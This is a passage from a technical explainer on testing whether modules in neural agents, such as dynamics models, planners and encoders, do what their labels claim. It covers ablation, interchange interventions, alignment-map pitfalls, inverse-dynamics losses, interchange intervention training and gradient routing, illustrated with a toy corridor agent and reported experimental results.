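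Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, produced the same pattern in an artificial network that had no separate modules for abstract and concrete words. The network converted the spelling of 40 words into meanings, and the meanings into sounds. It also had "clean-up" units, which helped it settle on an exact meaning. Removing connections from the spelling units mainly impaired its reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired its reading of concrete ones.

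In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria explains that both kinds of word used both routes through the network. Concrete words made more use of the clean-up units because the network represented them with more features of meaning, while abstract words depended more on the direct connections. Bullinaria thinks the remaining disagreement is about whether to call the two damaged sites "modules". But a researcher who labelled one site "abstract words" and the other "concrete words" would have been wrong about the function of both, even with a perfect double dissociation as evidence.

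Chance can also produce a double dissociation. Bullinaria reports that in small networks, a single unit's contribution to an output can be larger than the total from all units, so removing a few units has erratic effects. Many apparent double dissociations disappeared in larger networks. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism in which double dissociations are the tails of a bell curve of performance. An ablation study should therefore report the results of many lesions of the same size, including random ones, instead of only the most striking pair.

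### Putting a correct module in its place

Oracle substitution replaces a module, or its output, with a version known to be correct. If the system improves, the original module's errors were hurting performance. If it doesn't improve, the module may have been accurate already, or the rest of the system may not use its output. For example, the corridor agent that never uses its predictions would behave the same with a perfect dynamics model.

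Replacing a learned module with a correct one can make performance worse. Suppose a dynamics model always places the agent one cell too far right, and the planner has learned to subtract one. Given correct predictions, the planner will still subtract one and place the agent one cell too far left. The worse performance shows that the two modules share their own convention for position, not that the original predictions contained less information.

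The *do-wrapper* of Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, substitutes only part of a dynamics model's job. Its environments consist of 10 or 20 variables that influence one another over time by known rules, and an action sets one or two variables to new values. For each of six candidate actions, a planner simulates three steps and discards the action if a chosen variable would cross a safety threshold. It then picks the best of the remaining actions, or defers if there are none. A bad choice could come from misunderstanding the action or from predicting its later effects badly. The do-wrapper removes the first kind of error:

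1. The model predicts the next observation as if the agent did nothing.
2. The wrapper overwrites the variables that the action sets with their new values.
3. The model continues the rollout from there, with no further action.

This treatment of the action is exactly right in these environments, because an action fixes a variable's next value and reaches other variables only afterwards. Any remaining difference between models comes mainly from their dynamics. To compare environments of different difficulty, Madapathi scores each planner by

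(v − v_oracle) / (v_none − v_oracle),

where v is the planner's rate of safety violations, v_oracle is the rate with the true rules, and v_none is the rate for a planner that predicts no change. The table gives the averages for 10 variables when each action sets one of them.

| Dynamics model | Own handling of actions | With the do-wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| One small network per observed variable | 0.25 | The same |
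| One small network per latent number | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Single network (VAE) | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Recurrent network in the style of Dreamer | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Small transformer | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The two models in the top rows have the same design, except that one works on the observed variables and the other on numbers from a learned encoder. When an action sets the third variable, the latent model changes its third latent number, but nothing in training made that number stand for the third variable. The do-wrapper halves the latent model's score, so about half of that model's excess violations came from acting on a mislabelled interface. The single network seems to handle actions well only when they resemble its training data. When actions set two variables at once, which never happened in training, the do-wrapper lowers the single network's score from 0.40 to 0.28.

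Madapathi also corrects an earlier version of the work, in which the planner checked the safety threshold directly on latent numbers. With that check, the VAE and the Dreamer-style model violated the threshold in 24% and 50% of episodes. Neither model violated it when the planner first decoded the predictions into observed variables, and Madapathi withdrew the main safety claim. The earlier version had also presented its main model's causal graph as accurate because it differed from the true graph by only eight edges, but the true graph had eight edges in total and the model had learned none of them. The new results come from small artificial environments whose rules suit the best model, so they support the method of separating errors more than the ranking of the models.

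### Exchanging modules between separately trained systems

One test of an interface's label is whether the encoder from one training run works with the planner from another. End-to-end training doesn't determine which coordinates the encoder uses to represent information, so a direct swap usually tests whether the two runs happened to learn the same coordinates.

Suppose a planner's inputs should be the agent's cell and the goal's cell, but an encoder from another run outputs their sum and difference. The planner then uses the sum as the agent's cell and the difference as the goal's cell. Because the sum is always larger than the difference, the planner chooses left in all 20 situations, which is correct in 10 of them.

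The remedy is to align the coordinates first by running both encoders on the same observations and fitting an adaptor, a linear map that predicts one encoder's vectors from the other's. For the sum-and-difference code, the adaptor recovers the two cells exactly, and the agent takes the right step everywhere. But a comparison with the two narrower codes shows that behaviour alone is still a poor measure of success.

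| Encoder joined to a planner that expects two cells | Correct first steps after alignment | Variance in the cell numbers that the adaptor recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Sum and difference | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Signed distance | 20 of 20 | 62.5% |
| Direction | 20 of 20 | 50% |

For the direction code, the best linear adaptor turns "right" into (2, 4) and "left" into (4, 2), the average positions for each direction. The planner then always goes the right way, although it only ever receives one of two imaginary situations. The direction code therefore passes the exchange test when it should fail, unless the engineer also measures how well the vectors match. Schmidt and colleagues' comparison of encoders, described earlier, used such a measure. The engineer also needs to measure the match on new situations, because a flexible adaptor could memorise the ones used to train it.

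### Changing one variable at a time

Interchange interventions test the label's causal meaning directly. Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, provide a theory for them. They compare a neural network to the weather or an economy, in which very many small variables interact, and look for a simpler causal description that stays true when someone intervenes. The aim is to avoid plausible stories that have no connection to how the network works. The test has three ingredients:

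- The *high-level model* is a small program with named variables. It states how the output should change when any of them changes.
- The *alignment map* specifies which part of the network's vector stands for each variable. It may first change the coordinates, for example by a rotation, provided the change can be undone.
- *Interchange accuracy* is the share of interventions after which the network gives the same output as the high-level model.

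Suppose the alignment map φ divides a latent state into one part for the agent's cell and one for the goal's cell. The researcher takes two inputs, a base and a source, and applies φ to both latent states. She combines the base's goal part with the source's agent part, converts the result back to a latent state with φ⁻¹ and runs the rest of the network on it. Under the high-level model for the label "state", the agent should go right if the base's goal cell has a higher number than the source's agent cell.

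For example, the base has the agent in cell 2 and the goal in cell 4, and the source has the agent in cell 3 and the goal in cell 1. Copying only the agent's position from the source into the base puts the agent in cell 3 with the goal still in cell 4, so the agent should still go right. An encoder that returns the two cells passes, because swapping its first number changes (2, 4) to (3, 4). An encoder that returns the signed distance fails, because swapping its only number changes +2 to −2 and the agent goes left.

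There are 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of a base and a source. In 80 of them, the swap would put the agent on the goal, which leaves 320 for testing the label "state". The researcher can test the label "direction" on all 400 pairs by swapping the whole latent state and checking for the source's action.

| Encoder | As "state" | As "direction" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's cell and goal's cell | 320 of 320 | 400 of 400 |
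| Sum and difference, swapping the first number | 240 of 320 | 400 of 400 |
| Sum and difference, after a linear change of coordinates | 320 of 320 | 400 of 400 |
| Signed distance | 240 of 320 | 400 of 400 |
| Direction | 240 of 320 | 400 of 400 |

All the codes fit the label "direction", but only those that hold both cells can fit the label "state". To distinguish signed distance from direction, the researcher would need an output that depends on distance, such as the agent's estimate of value.

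Swapping the signed distance gives the right action in 240 of 320 pairs, or 75%, which is the same score as leaving the network alone. Leaving it alone scores this well because the right action is the same for the agent's old and new cells in all but 80 pairs. Scoring only those 80 pairs would also be misleading, because the swap gives the right new action in 70 of them but also changes the action in 70 of the 240 pairs where it should stay the same. A report of interchange accuracy should therefore give the accuracy on each group of pairs and the score for no intervention.

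Swapping the whole latent state could hardly fail here, because the last module has no other input. In a real agent, the test can still reveal bypasses. If the action still follows the base after the swap, some information about the situation must reach the last module by another path.

Passing the test for "state" also doesn't show how the last module makes its choice. To find out whether it compares predictions, the researcher can swap the predicted results of going left and going right. A planner should then reverse its action in all 20 situations, whereas the agent that ignores its predictions reverses none. The paired-plan test for language agents likewise changes the content while keeping the form normal.

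### When the alignment map does the work

Researchers fix the high-level model before the test, but they often search for the alignment map that gives the best accuracy. That search can go wrong in two ways, even when the final score is perfect.

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described an illusion that can arise when someone replaces a network's activity along a single direction. Suppose the corridor agent correctly computes whether to go left or right as a number p, which is −1 for left and +1 for right. A second number, u, also tracks this choice, but no later module uses it. A third number, w, is always zero in normal use, but it can affect the last module, which goes right whenever p + 3w is positive.

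Suppose the agent should go left in the base, where p = −1, u = −1 and w = 0, and the source has u = +1 and w = 0. Replacing either u or w alone with its source value does not change the action. Replacing the activity along the diagonal between them changes (u, w) from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This raises p + 3w from −1 to 2, so the agent goes right. The diagonal therefore appears to store the agent's direction, but the intervention has activated a path that the network never uses.

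In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would accept, since a genuine representation can be spread over several dimensions, including some that later weights ignore. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions. The reply is a good reason not to reject a direction just because later weights ignore part of it. In the corridor example, though, checking the values of w would settle the matter, because the intervention sets w to 1 and w is never 1 in normal operation.

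A more general objection is that the alignment map can be too powerful. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. In the corridor, suppose a direction encoder returns +1.24 when the agent is in cell 2 and the goal is in cell 4. The sign gives the direction, and the decimals happen to record the two cells. A complicated enough map could recover the cells from the decimals, even though the last module uses only the sign.

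An unrestricted map can read the agent's cell and the goal's cell from the decimals. To move the agent to cell 5 when the goal is in cell 4, it looks up the code for that pair, −1.54, and writes it into the network. The agent goes left, as the high-level model predicts, and all 320 interventions succeed. But the two cells are compared in the map, which sets the minus sign, and not in the last module. A linear map can only rescale the single number, so its best score is 75%, the same as with no intervention.

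Most researchers therefore restrict alignment maps to linear ones. One argument for this is that the next module usually begins by computing weighted sums, so a linear map finds information in a form that the module can use immediately. But a linear map can miss a genuine code. The tangled code for the cart, in which the second number was the velocity plus the square of the position, would fail a linear test although a later module could learn to untangle it. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. In practice, several other limits can restore some content to the test:

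- *Fit the map to content alone.* If the map learns where the agent's cell is stored without access to the agent's actions, it will change +1.24 to +1.54, and the action will stay the same.
- *Test new combinations.* A lookup table has no entry for a pair of cells that was missing when it was built.
- *Run the same search on a network with random weights.* If the score is as high there, the map is doing the work.
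- *Stay within the normal range.* The vectors inserted into the network should resemble those that it produces by itself.

None of these tests is sufficient alone. A flexible map could learn the rule for the sign and apply it to new pairs, and a random network can retain usable information about its input. Passing a test is the strongest evidence when the map is simple and fails on the controls.

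### Searches that ignore the drawn boundaries

The tests above take the modules in the architecture diagram as given. But the forecasts an agent uses might come from parts of two modules, or from two copies of the same mechanism in different places. Two methods instead search the whole network for the parts that perform each function.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular*, look for the individual weights in a network that perform a chosen function, such as addition. They freeze the trained network and train a mask that keeps or removes each weight, rewarding it for performing the function and penalising it for keeping unnecessary weights. The weights that survive are sufficient for the function. Inverting the mask, so that only the other weights remain, tests whether the surviving weights are also necessary.

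In one task, networks had to add a to b and c to d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. An efficient solution would use one adder twice. To make this possible, the researchers presented the pairs one at a time to a feedforward network and to one version of a recurrent network. After they removed the weights needed for the first sum, the feedforward network got that sum right 20% of the time but still got the second right 94% of the time. For the recurrent network, the figures were 4% and 96%. Each network had therefore learned addition twice, in separate sets of weights. Correcting one adder would have left the other unchanged, and the same failure of exclusivity matters in an agent with two forecasts.

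Choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training, so a mask can overstate what a network does. A mask that finds a good forecaster in a policy network shows that the kept weights can forecast, but the whole network may never use them that way. Csordás and colleagues therefore rely more on which functions fail when they remove weights than on how many weights two functions share. They also note that inverting a mask works only if the functions use entirely separate weights.

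Saha and colleagues look for functions that are separate in the network's activity but mixed within each neuron. They search for a change of coordinates that puts the information for one task into one block of numbers, the information for another task into a second, and everything else into a third. The search can be limited to reordering the neurons, or it can allow rotations or any invertible linear map that doesn't stretch some directions too much more than others. They then set each task's block to zero while the network runs.

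The score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, with a minimum of zero. If the intended drops are 40 and 50 points and the unintended ones are 5 and 10, the score is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. The table shows scores for recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks, including pointing away from a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Softplus and tanh are functions that a neuron can apply to its input.

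| Change of coordinates | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| None, with neurons assigned by task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks separated the tasks, but single neurons examined on their own showed no sign of it. A flexible map could have created the separation itself, so Saha and colleagues ran controls on the networks that reported motion or colour. The learned maps scored 0.261 on average, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled targets. For pairs of tasks that share most of their computation, even the best maps scored at most about 0.05.

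These controls are good evidence that the separation was already in the networks. But the score measures a double dissociation, so Plaut's argument applies here too. Two subspaces can be necessary for different tasks without each performing the whole of its task. For large vision and language models, Saha and colleagues measured only whether each subspace grouped similar inputs together and didn't ablate anything, so their claims about those models are more about what the subspaces represent than what they do.

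### A procedure for the four claims

The tests work best in an order that follows the four claims in a module's name, because a failure at one stage often changes what the next test needs to look for. Someone testing a module labelled "dynamics model" could proceed as follows:

1. *Prediction*: write down the label as a high-level model before examining the network. Name the variables, and state which changes to them should alter the agent's action and which should not. If "next state" means only "whatever the module returns", no test can contradict it.
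2. *Content*: probe the output for the next state, using a simple probe and a control suited to the data. If a linear probe fails, try a slightly stronger one before concluding that the information is missing.
3. *Function*: run the module on every available action and compare its predictions with what really happens, both after one step and over longer rollouts. Latent rollout consistency is one such comparison. Then probe the module's input. If the next state for each action is already there, the encoder has done the prediction and the dynamics model only copies it.
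4. *Use*: change the output to another realistic prediction and check whether the agent's action follows. Include changes that should leave the action alone, and compare the results with those for no change. Add oracle substitution to measure how much the module's errors cost.
5. *Exclusivity*: look for the same prediction in the encoder, the memory, the policy and the value function, and intervene on every copy that turns up. If the agent still acts on the old forecast after someone has changed the labelled one, another copy is in control.

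Each stage needs inputs that the trained agent would rarely produce. For example, a dynamics model that ignores the action would pass the third stage on data from an agent that always walks to the goal, but would fail if the data included a few random steps. Data from a second policy can show whether the latent state describes the situation or the trained agent's habits.

An engineer can also test a label by changing the environment, as in the motor swap described earlier, or by lengthening the corridor or changing the lamp's pattern. Failure after such a change doesn't prove that the label was wrong in the original corridor, but it limits where people can rely on it. An agent may compare predictions in familiar situations and fall back on habit elsewhere, so recording a result for each kind of input is more useful than recording one average.

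Exclusivity is the hardest claim to establish, because a search that finds no second forecast may have been too weak. One way to check the search is to build an agent with a known second forecast in its policy network, train it on the same task, and have a researcher who doesn't know where the forecast is apply the same methods. If the search misses the planted forecast, its failure to find one in the original agent is little evidence that none exists.

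## Training modules to keep to their labels

If a planner ignores its forecasts, an engineer can retrain the agent in a way that makes this fault harder to learn. She can block some of the gradients between modules, add terms to the loss, or reward the agent for responding correctly to swapped vectors. Each method supports only some of what a module's name implies.

### Stopped gradients and training in stages

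Call the module that picks actions the controller, whether it is a planner or a policy. In end-to-end training, its loss L also changes the encoder's weights θ, through the latent state z:

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂z)·(∂z/∂θ).

A stop-gradient operator between the encoder and the controller passes the encoder's output z forward unchanged but sets the gradient from the controller to the encoder to zero. The controller still learns from reward, while the encoder learns only from its own losses. Training in stages has the same effect. The engineer trains the encoder and the dynamics model, freezes their weights, and then trains the controller. The frozen modules cannot adapt when the controller reaches new situations.

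In the corridor, this removes the pressure towards the direction code. An encoder that has learned to redraw the picture keeps its 20 latent states, even if the controller needs fewer. But if the training data come from an agent with fixed habits, the latent state can still depend on that agent's policy.

Training a world model without reward also doesn't make it accurate in the states a planner needs. Schmidt and colleagues trained the reward-free LeWorldModel on random movements in Reacher. On new random movements, its rollouts were 95.2% consistent over one second. Yet the planner that used them earned a reward of 21 out of 1,000 and reached only 14.7% of goals 25 steps away. Schmidt and colleagues think the planner's search led to states that are rare under random movement, where the model extrapolates poorly.

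A controller can also ignore a frozen model. The corridor agent that subtracts one cell number from the other would learn the same subtraction if its controller were trained in a separate stage. Removing the latent state from the controller's inputs forces it to use the predictions, but not to compare them. It could use only the forecast for a step right, and go right unless that step would put the agent past the goal. This rule gives the shortest path in all 20 situations.

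### Extra targets for the encoder

Another approach is to train the encoder on targets it can meet only if its output is what its name says. The most direct method is to supervise that output with correct labels, as in the neural module networks described earlier. This requires labelled data, and the output vector can still carry other information. Reconstructing the observation needs no labels and encourages the encoder to separate situations that look different. But the encoder may use much of its capacity on the background, and a flexible decoder can reconstruct the observation even from a tangled code.

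An inverse-dynamics loss trains the encoder to keep information closer to what a controller needs. A small extra module receives the latent states before and after a step and predicts the action taken between them. Training backpropagates its errors into the encoder, and the engineer discards the module afterwards. The recorded data usually include the actions already, so they need no extra labelling.

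In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained a joint-embedding system with only two loss terms, the error in the predicted latent state and a multiple of the error in the inferred action. They used the second term to stop the system from giving every observation the same latent state. Other systems prevent this by freezing a pretrained encoder or by stopping the gradient on the prediction target.

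In the researchers' simplest test, actions moved a coloured dot around a white canvas. The latent state had 64 numbers, but nearly all its variation lay along two directions, which matched the dot's two coordinates. When the researchers added a second dot that moved at random, the encoder left it out, because that dot's position doesn't help identify the action and encoding it would only have made prediction harder.

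### Forward prediction with two outcomes merged

Inverse dynamics also penalises an encoder that merges the outcomes of two transitions. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that forward prediction can have zero error on both transitions despite this fault.

Suppose the agent is in cell 3 and the goal is in cell 5. A step left (action −1) leads to cell 2 and a step right (action +1) leads to cell 4, but the encoder maps both cells to the same latent state. A dynamics model that predicts this state for either action is exactly right, because its target is also the encoder's output. A planner that uses the model cannot distinguish between the two steps.

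The inverse module receives identical inputs for both transitions, so it must make one guess b for both. If the data contain action a₁ with probability p and action a₂ otherwise, its expected squared error is

p(b − a₁)² + (1 − p)(b − a₂)² = (b − ā)² + p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₂)²,

where ā is the average action. The best guess is ā, which leaves the second term. With left and right equally common, the module guesses 0 and its error is ¼ × 4 = 1. The encoder can lower this only by separating the two outcomes.

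The penalty depends on the data. If 90% of the steps from cell 3 go right, the penalty falls to 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, and if all of them do, it is zero. The problem is worse when the data come from an agent that always walks towards the goal, because the direction code alone then identifies every action. An encoder could reach zero inverse error by storing the policy, which is the fault the engineer wanted to prevent.

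Shi and colleagues' measurements suggest that most of their encoder's information about the action lay in the change between latent states rather than in either state alone. They tested the encoder on Push-T, where an agent pushes a block into a target position. Probes given the change between two latent states predicted the action with an R² of 0.846, compared with 0.254 for the better of the two states alone.

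### What inverse dynamics keeps and drops

To test planning, Shi and colleagues added the inverse loss to LeWorldModel and drew the same recorded movements in one or several visual styles. The table shows the percentage of goals the planner reached.

| Task | One style, without inverse loss | One style, with it | Many styles, without it | Many styles, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 72.2% | 87.5% | 9.1% | 77.2% |
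| TwoRoom (navigation) | 88.5% | 91.1% | 53.2% | 97.3% |
| Cube (robot arm) | 60.9% | 71.1% | 60.7% | 75.4% |
| Reacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two controls on Push-T show that the gain comes from the inverse loss's effect on the encoder. Stopping the loss's gradient before it reached the encoder cut success from 75.5% to 21.1%, and shuffling the action labels instead cut it to 9.4%. Stopping a gradient can therefore also block corrections that the encoder needs.

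The gain mostly disappeared with unfamiliar styles, where the success rate was 13.4% with the inverse loss and 4.2% without it. Shi and colleagues did not measure whether the encoders trained without the inverse loss had merged outcomes, so the proposition offers only a possible explanation for their failure.

Forward and inverse prediction can both be perfect even if the latent state leaves out part of the full state. In the corridor, an encoder that returns only the agent's cell, and not the goal, makes both errors zero, because the cell and the action determine the next cell, and two successive cells determine the action. (If the cell stays at 1, the agent walked left into the wall.)

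Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard information that a later task needs. In Push-T, a probe recovered the block's orientation with an R² of 0.882 when the model was trained with their inverse loss, compared with 0.987 when it used LeWorldModel's own loss for spreading out latent states. Their encoder also takes one frame at a time, so it cannot represent velocity. Planning did not suffer in their tests. The two versions performed about equally on three tasks, and on Cube the inverse loss gave 84% success, compared with 59% for LeWorldModel's loss.

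### Rewarding the right response to a swap

Losses on the encoder don't train the controller to use the encoder's output. Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2022, does so by turning the interchange test into a loss. The designer fixes the high-level program and the alignment map in advance, then trains the network to give the same output as the program when values from another input are swapped into both.

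One training step in the corridor could go as follows:

1. *Run two inputs.* In the base, the agent is in cell 4 and the goal in cell 2. In the source, the agent is in cell 3 and the goal in cell 5.
2. *Swap.* Copy the half of the latent state assigned to the agent's cell from the source into the base.
3. *Find the right answer.* The program now has the agent in cell 3 and the goal in cell 2, so the answer is left.
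4. *Compute the loss.* This is −ln P(left), where P(left) is the probability the network gives to left after the swap.
5. *Adjust the weights.* The gradient passes back through the last module and into both runs of the encoder.

Suppose the encoder has stored the signed distance in the agent's half and nothing in the goal's half. The swap changes the distance from −2 to +2, and the last module gives the action "right" a probability of 0.9. The loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.30, compared with 0.11 for an ordinary input on which the correct action has a probability of 0.9. Changing the last module alone can't fix this, because its input no longer contains the base's goal, so the encoder has to store the two cells separately.

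The same method can train a planner to compare forecasts. The engineer swaps the predicted results of stepping left and stepping right, and rewards the planner for choosing the opposite action. The rule that uses only the forecast for stepping right is then correct in 4 of the 20 situations, so the loss penalises it heavily.

If the loss reaches its minimum on every valid swap, the last module responds to the labelled parts as the program specifies. This guarantee covers only the swaps in the training set. It also requires a designer who can write the program, which is easy for a corridor and hard for city traffic. The 2022 experiments used artificial tasks with known programs.

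Even with this method, a network could pass every swap and still use a shortcut to choose its actions in normal operation. Each half of the latent state might carry a tag that identifies the whole picture. The last module could then compare the two cells when the tags differ and use the shortcut when they match, as they always do in normal operation. Smaller halves leave less room for such tags.

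### Choosing which weights learn from which data

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control where a network learns something instead of what it outputs. For each training example, the designer supplies a mask m with an entry for each internal number h. A layer then passes on

m·h + (1 − m)·stop(h),

where stop is the stop-gradient operator. The two terms always add up to h, so the mask leaves the network's output alone. Only the gradient changes, because it is multiplied by m on its way back. An entry of 1 lets the example correct the weights behind that number, and an entry of 0 prevents it from doing so through that path.

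Cloud and colleagues trained an encoder to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They used masks to send the gradients for digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and those for 5–9 to the other 16, and added a penalty on large values. They then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It redrew the digits 5–9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, so little information about those digits had reached that half.

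A second experiment used an agent in a 5 × 5 grid with two kinds of target, diamonds and ghosts. The researchers wanted it to reach diamonds, but only some training episodes were labelled with the type of target. The policy network had two submodules, called experts, one for each type. A labelled episode updated only the expert for the target it ended at, while an unlabelled episode updated the whole network. With 5% of targets labelled, the diamond expert used on its own did about as well as other training methods with six times as many labels. An agent trained on reward alone learned to avoid ghosts where there were labels and to walk to nearby ghosts where there were no labels.

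Cloud and colleagues attribute the success with few labels to what they call absorption. Training on labelled examples creates useful features in the chosen region. Those features also reduce the network's errors on similar unlabelled examples, so training does less to make the rest of the network learn the same thing.

The main uncertainty is whether the capability stays in the region. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology words to one region of a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, then deleted the region. The loss rose by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After brief training on ordinary text and then on two of the biology examples, the increases were 0.18 on the biology texts and 0.03 on web text. The deletion therefore removed something specific to biology, along with much else that the model could quickly relearn.

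In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used stricter masks on the weights. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, letting the labelled Spanish update only a small region of weights, and deleted that region after training. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label. The remaining weights had learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This percentage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

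Shilov and colleagues then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the lost performance took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for a model that had never trained on articles about biology and related subjects. A model made to unlearn biology after training needed 13 million. The method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. They measured only prediction loss because their models were too small for tests of dangerous skills.

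Two newer designs build the region in as a separate module:

- Anthropic describes GRAM, which adds small modules to a language model and switches each one on for its own type of data. It also switches on a random module now and then during general training, so that the model works whichever modules remain. *modular pretraining enables access control* reports that when few data have labels, deleting a GRAM module removes a capability better than filtering the data does.
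- *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies masks to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many experts. Hazardous text updates only the removable experts and general text updates only the original ones, but both update the routers.

Gradient routing separates subjects more easily than stages of a computation. Spanish text can update one region of a network and English text another. But a single step in the corridor requires perception, prediction and choice, so labeling the data can't determine which of the three it should train. To separate them, a designer has to route gradients by loss instead, sending prediction errors to the dynamics model and reward errors to the controller, which again means using stopped gradients.

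### Dynamics that training should determine

The laboratory that developed World2vec also introduced latent rollout consistency, the score Schmidt and colleagues use to evaluate it. World2vec builds on proofs that, under idealised conditions, certain losses determine the latent state up to an affine change of coordinates (a shift combined with stretching, rotating or mixing). Under those conditions, training with those losses could not produce a tangled code like the one for the cart.

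World2vec differs from LeWorldModel in two main ways. Its dynamics model returns a rate of change, which the system adds to the present state:

next z = z + Δt·f̂(z, a).

For the cart described earlier, at position 2 with velocity 1 and action 1, the correct rate of change over a time step of 1 is (1, 1). The loss also covers whole rollouts of 10 to 40 steps, so it penalizes errors that compound. Another term spreads out the latent states, and no term uses reward.

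In one version, lengthening the training rollouts from 1 step to 20 raised consistency over one second from 59.3% to 90.2% on Pendulum and from zero to 86.4% on CartPole. The better of the two final versions averaged 97.7% over three tasks, compared with 52.3% for DreamerV3. With images as input, it earned rewards of 826 on Pendulum and 895 on Reacher. It earned only 232 on CartPole, although its rollouts there were also 97.7% consistent, so a high consistency score does not guarantee control. World2vec did solve CartPole when its input was a fixed nonlinear function of the state instead of images.

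Schmidt and colleagues also tried to recover equations of motion from 71 chaotic systems, using a fixed function to turn each system's few variables into 50 numbers. They limited the dynamics model to polynomials with few terms, and it did about as well as an unrestricted network. An affine map from the latent state typically recovered 97% of the variance in the true variables when the systems had the most random noise, and about 70% when they had none. Noise helps because it makes the variables vary in more directions. They had to supply the highest power the polynomials could contain. They print the recovered equations for one system, chosen from the ten with the best rollouts.

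Some of world2vec's lead in consistency may come from the test data, which were random movements like those it trained on and unlike those DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 trained on. Its training loss is also similar to the consistency score, which may add to the lead. The rewards are stronger evidence because the simulator defines them, but in the work described here, no other group has confirmed either result.

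### Costs and untested scales

| Method | Claim it mainly supports | Extra information | Scale of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics | Content | Recorded actions | Simulated control, about 15 million parameters |
| world2vec | Function | Recorded actions | Three control tasks, about 300,000 parameters |
| Interchange intervention training | Use | A program that gives the answer after each swap | Artificial tasks |
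| Gradient routing | Exclusivity, in part | Labels for some of the data | Language models up to 0.7 billion parameters |

Gradient routing is the only one of the four methods that has been tested on sizeable language models, and even those were far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. It only partly supports exclusivity because it confines just what the network learns from labelled examples. A policy network that learns from reward could still develop its own forecasts, as the Sokoban and chess networks did.

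Performance is harder to compare. Inverse dynamics and world2vec improved planning over similar systems trained without reward, so a better-defined latent state did not hurt performance on those tasks. But TD-MPC2, which is trained with reward, got nearly four times world2vec's reward on CartPole from images, despite its poor rollouts. A designer who cares only about reward on one fixed task therefore has little reason to switch.

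Whichever method the engineer uses, a measure she trained on is weaker evidence afterwards that the modules match their labels. An agent trained on swaps should pass an interchange test with similar swaps, even if it works differently in normal use. She should therefore save a different test for after training. In the corridor, she could train the planner on swapped forecasts, then reverse the motors, retrain only the dynamics model and see which way the agent walks.
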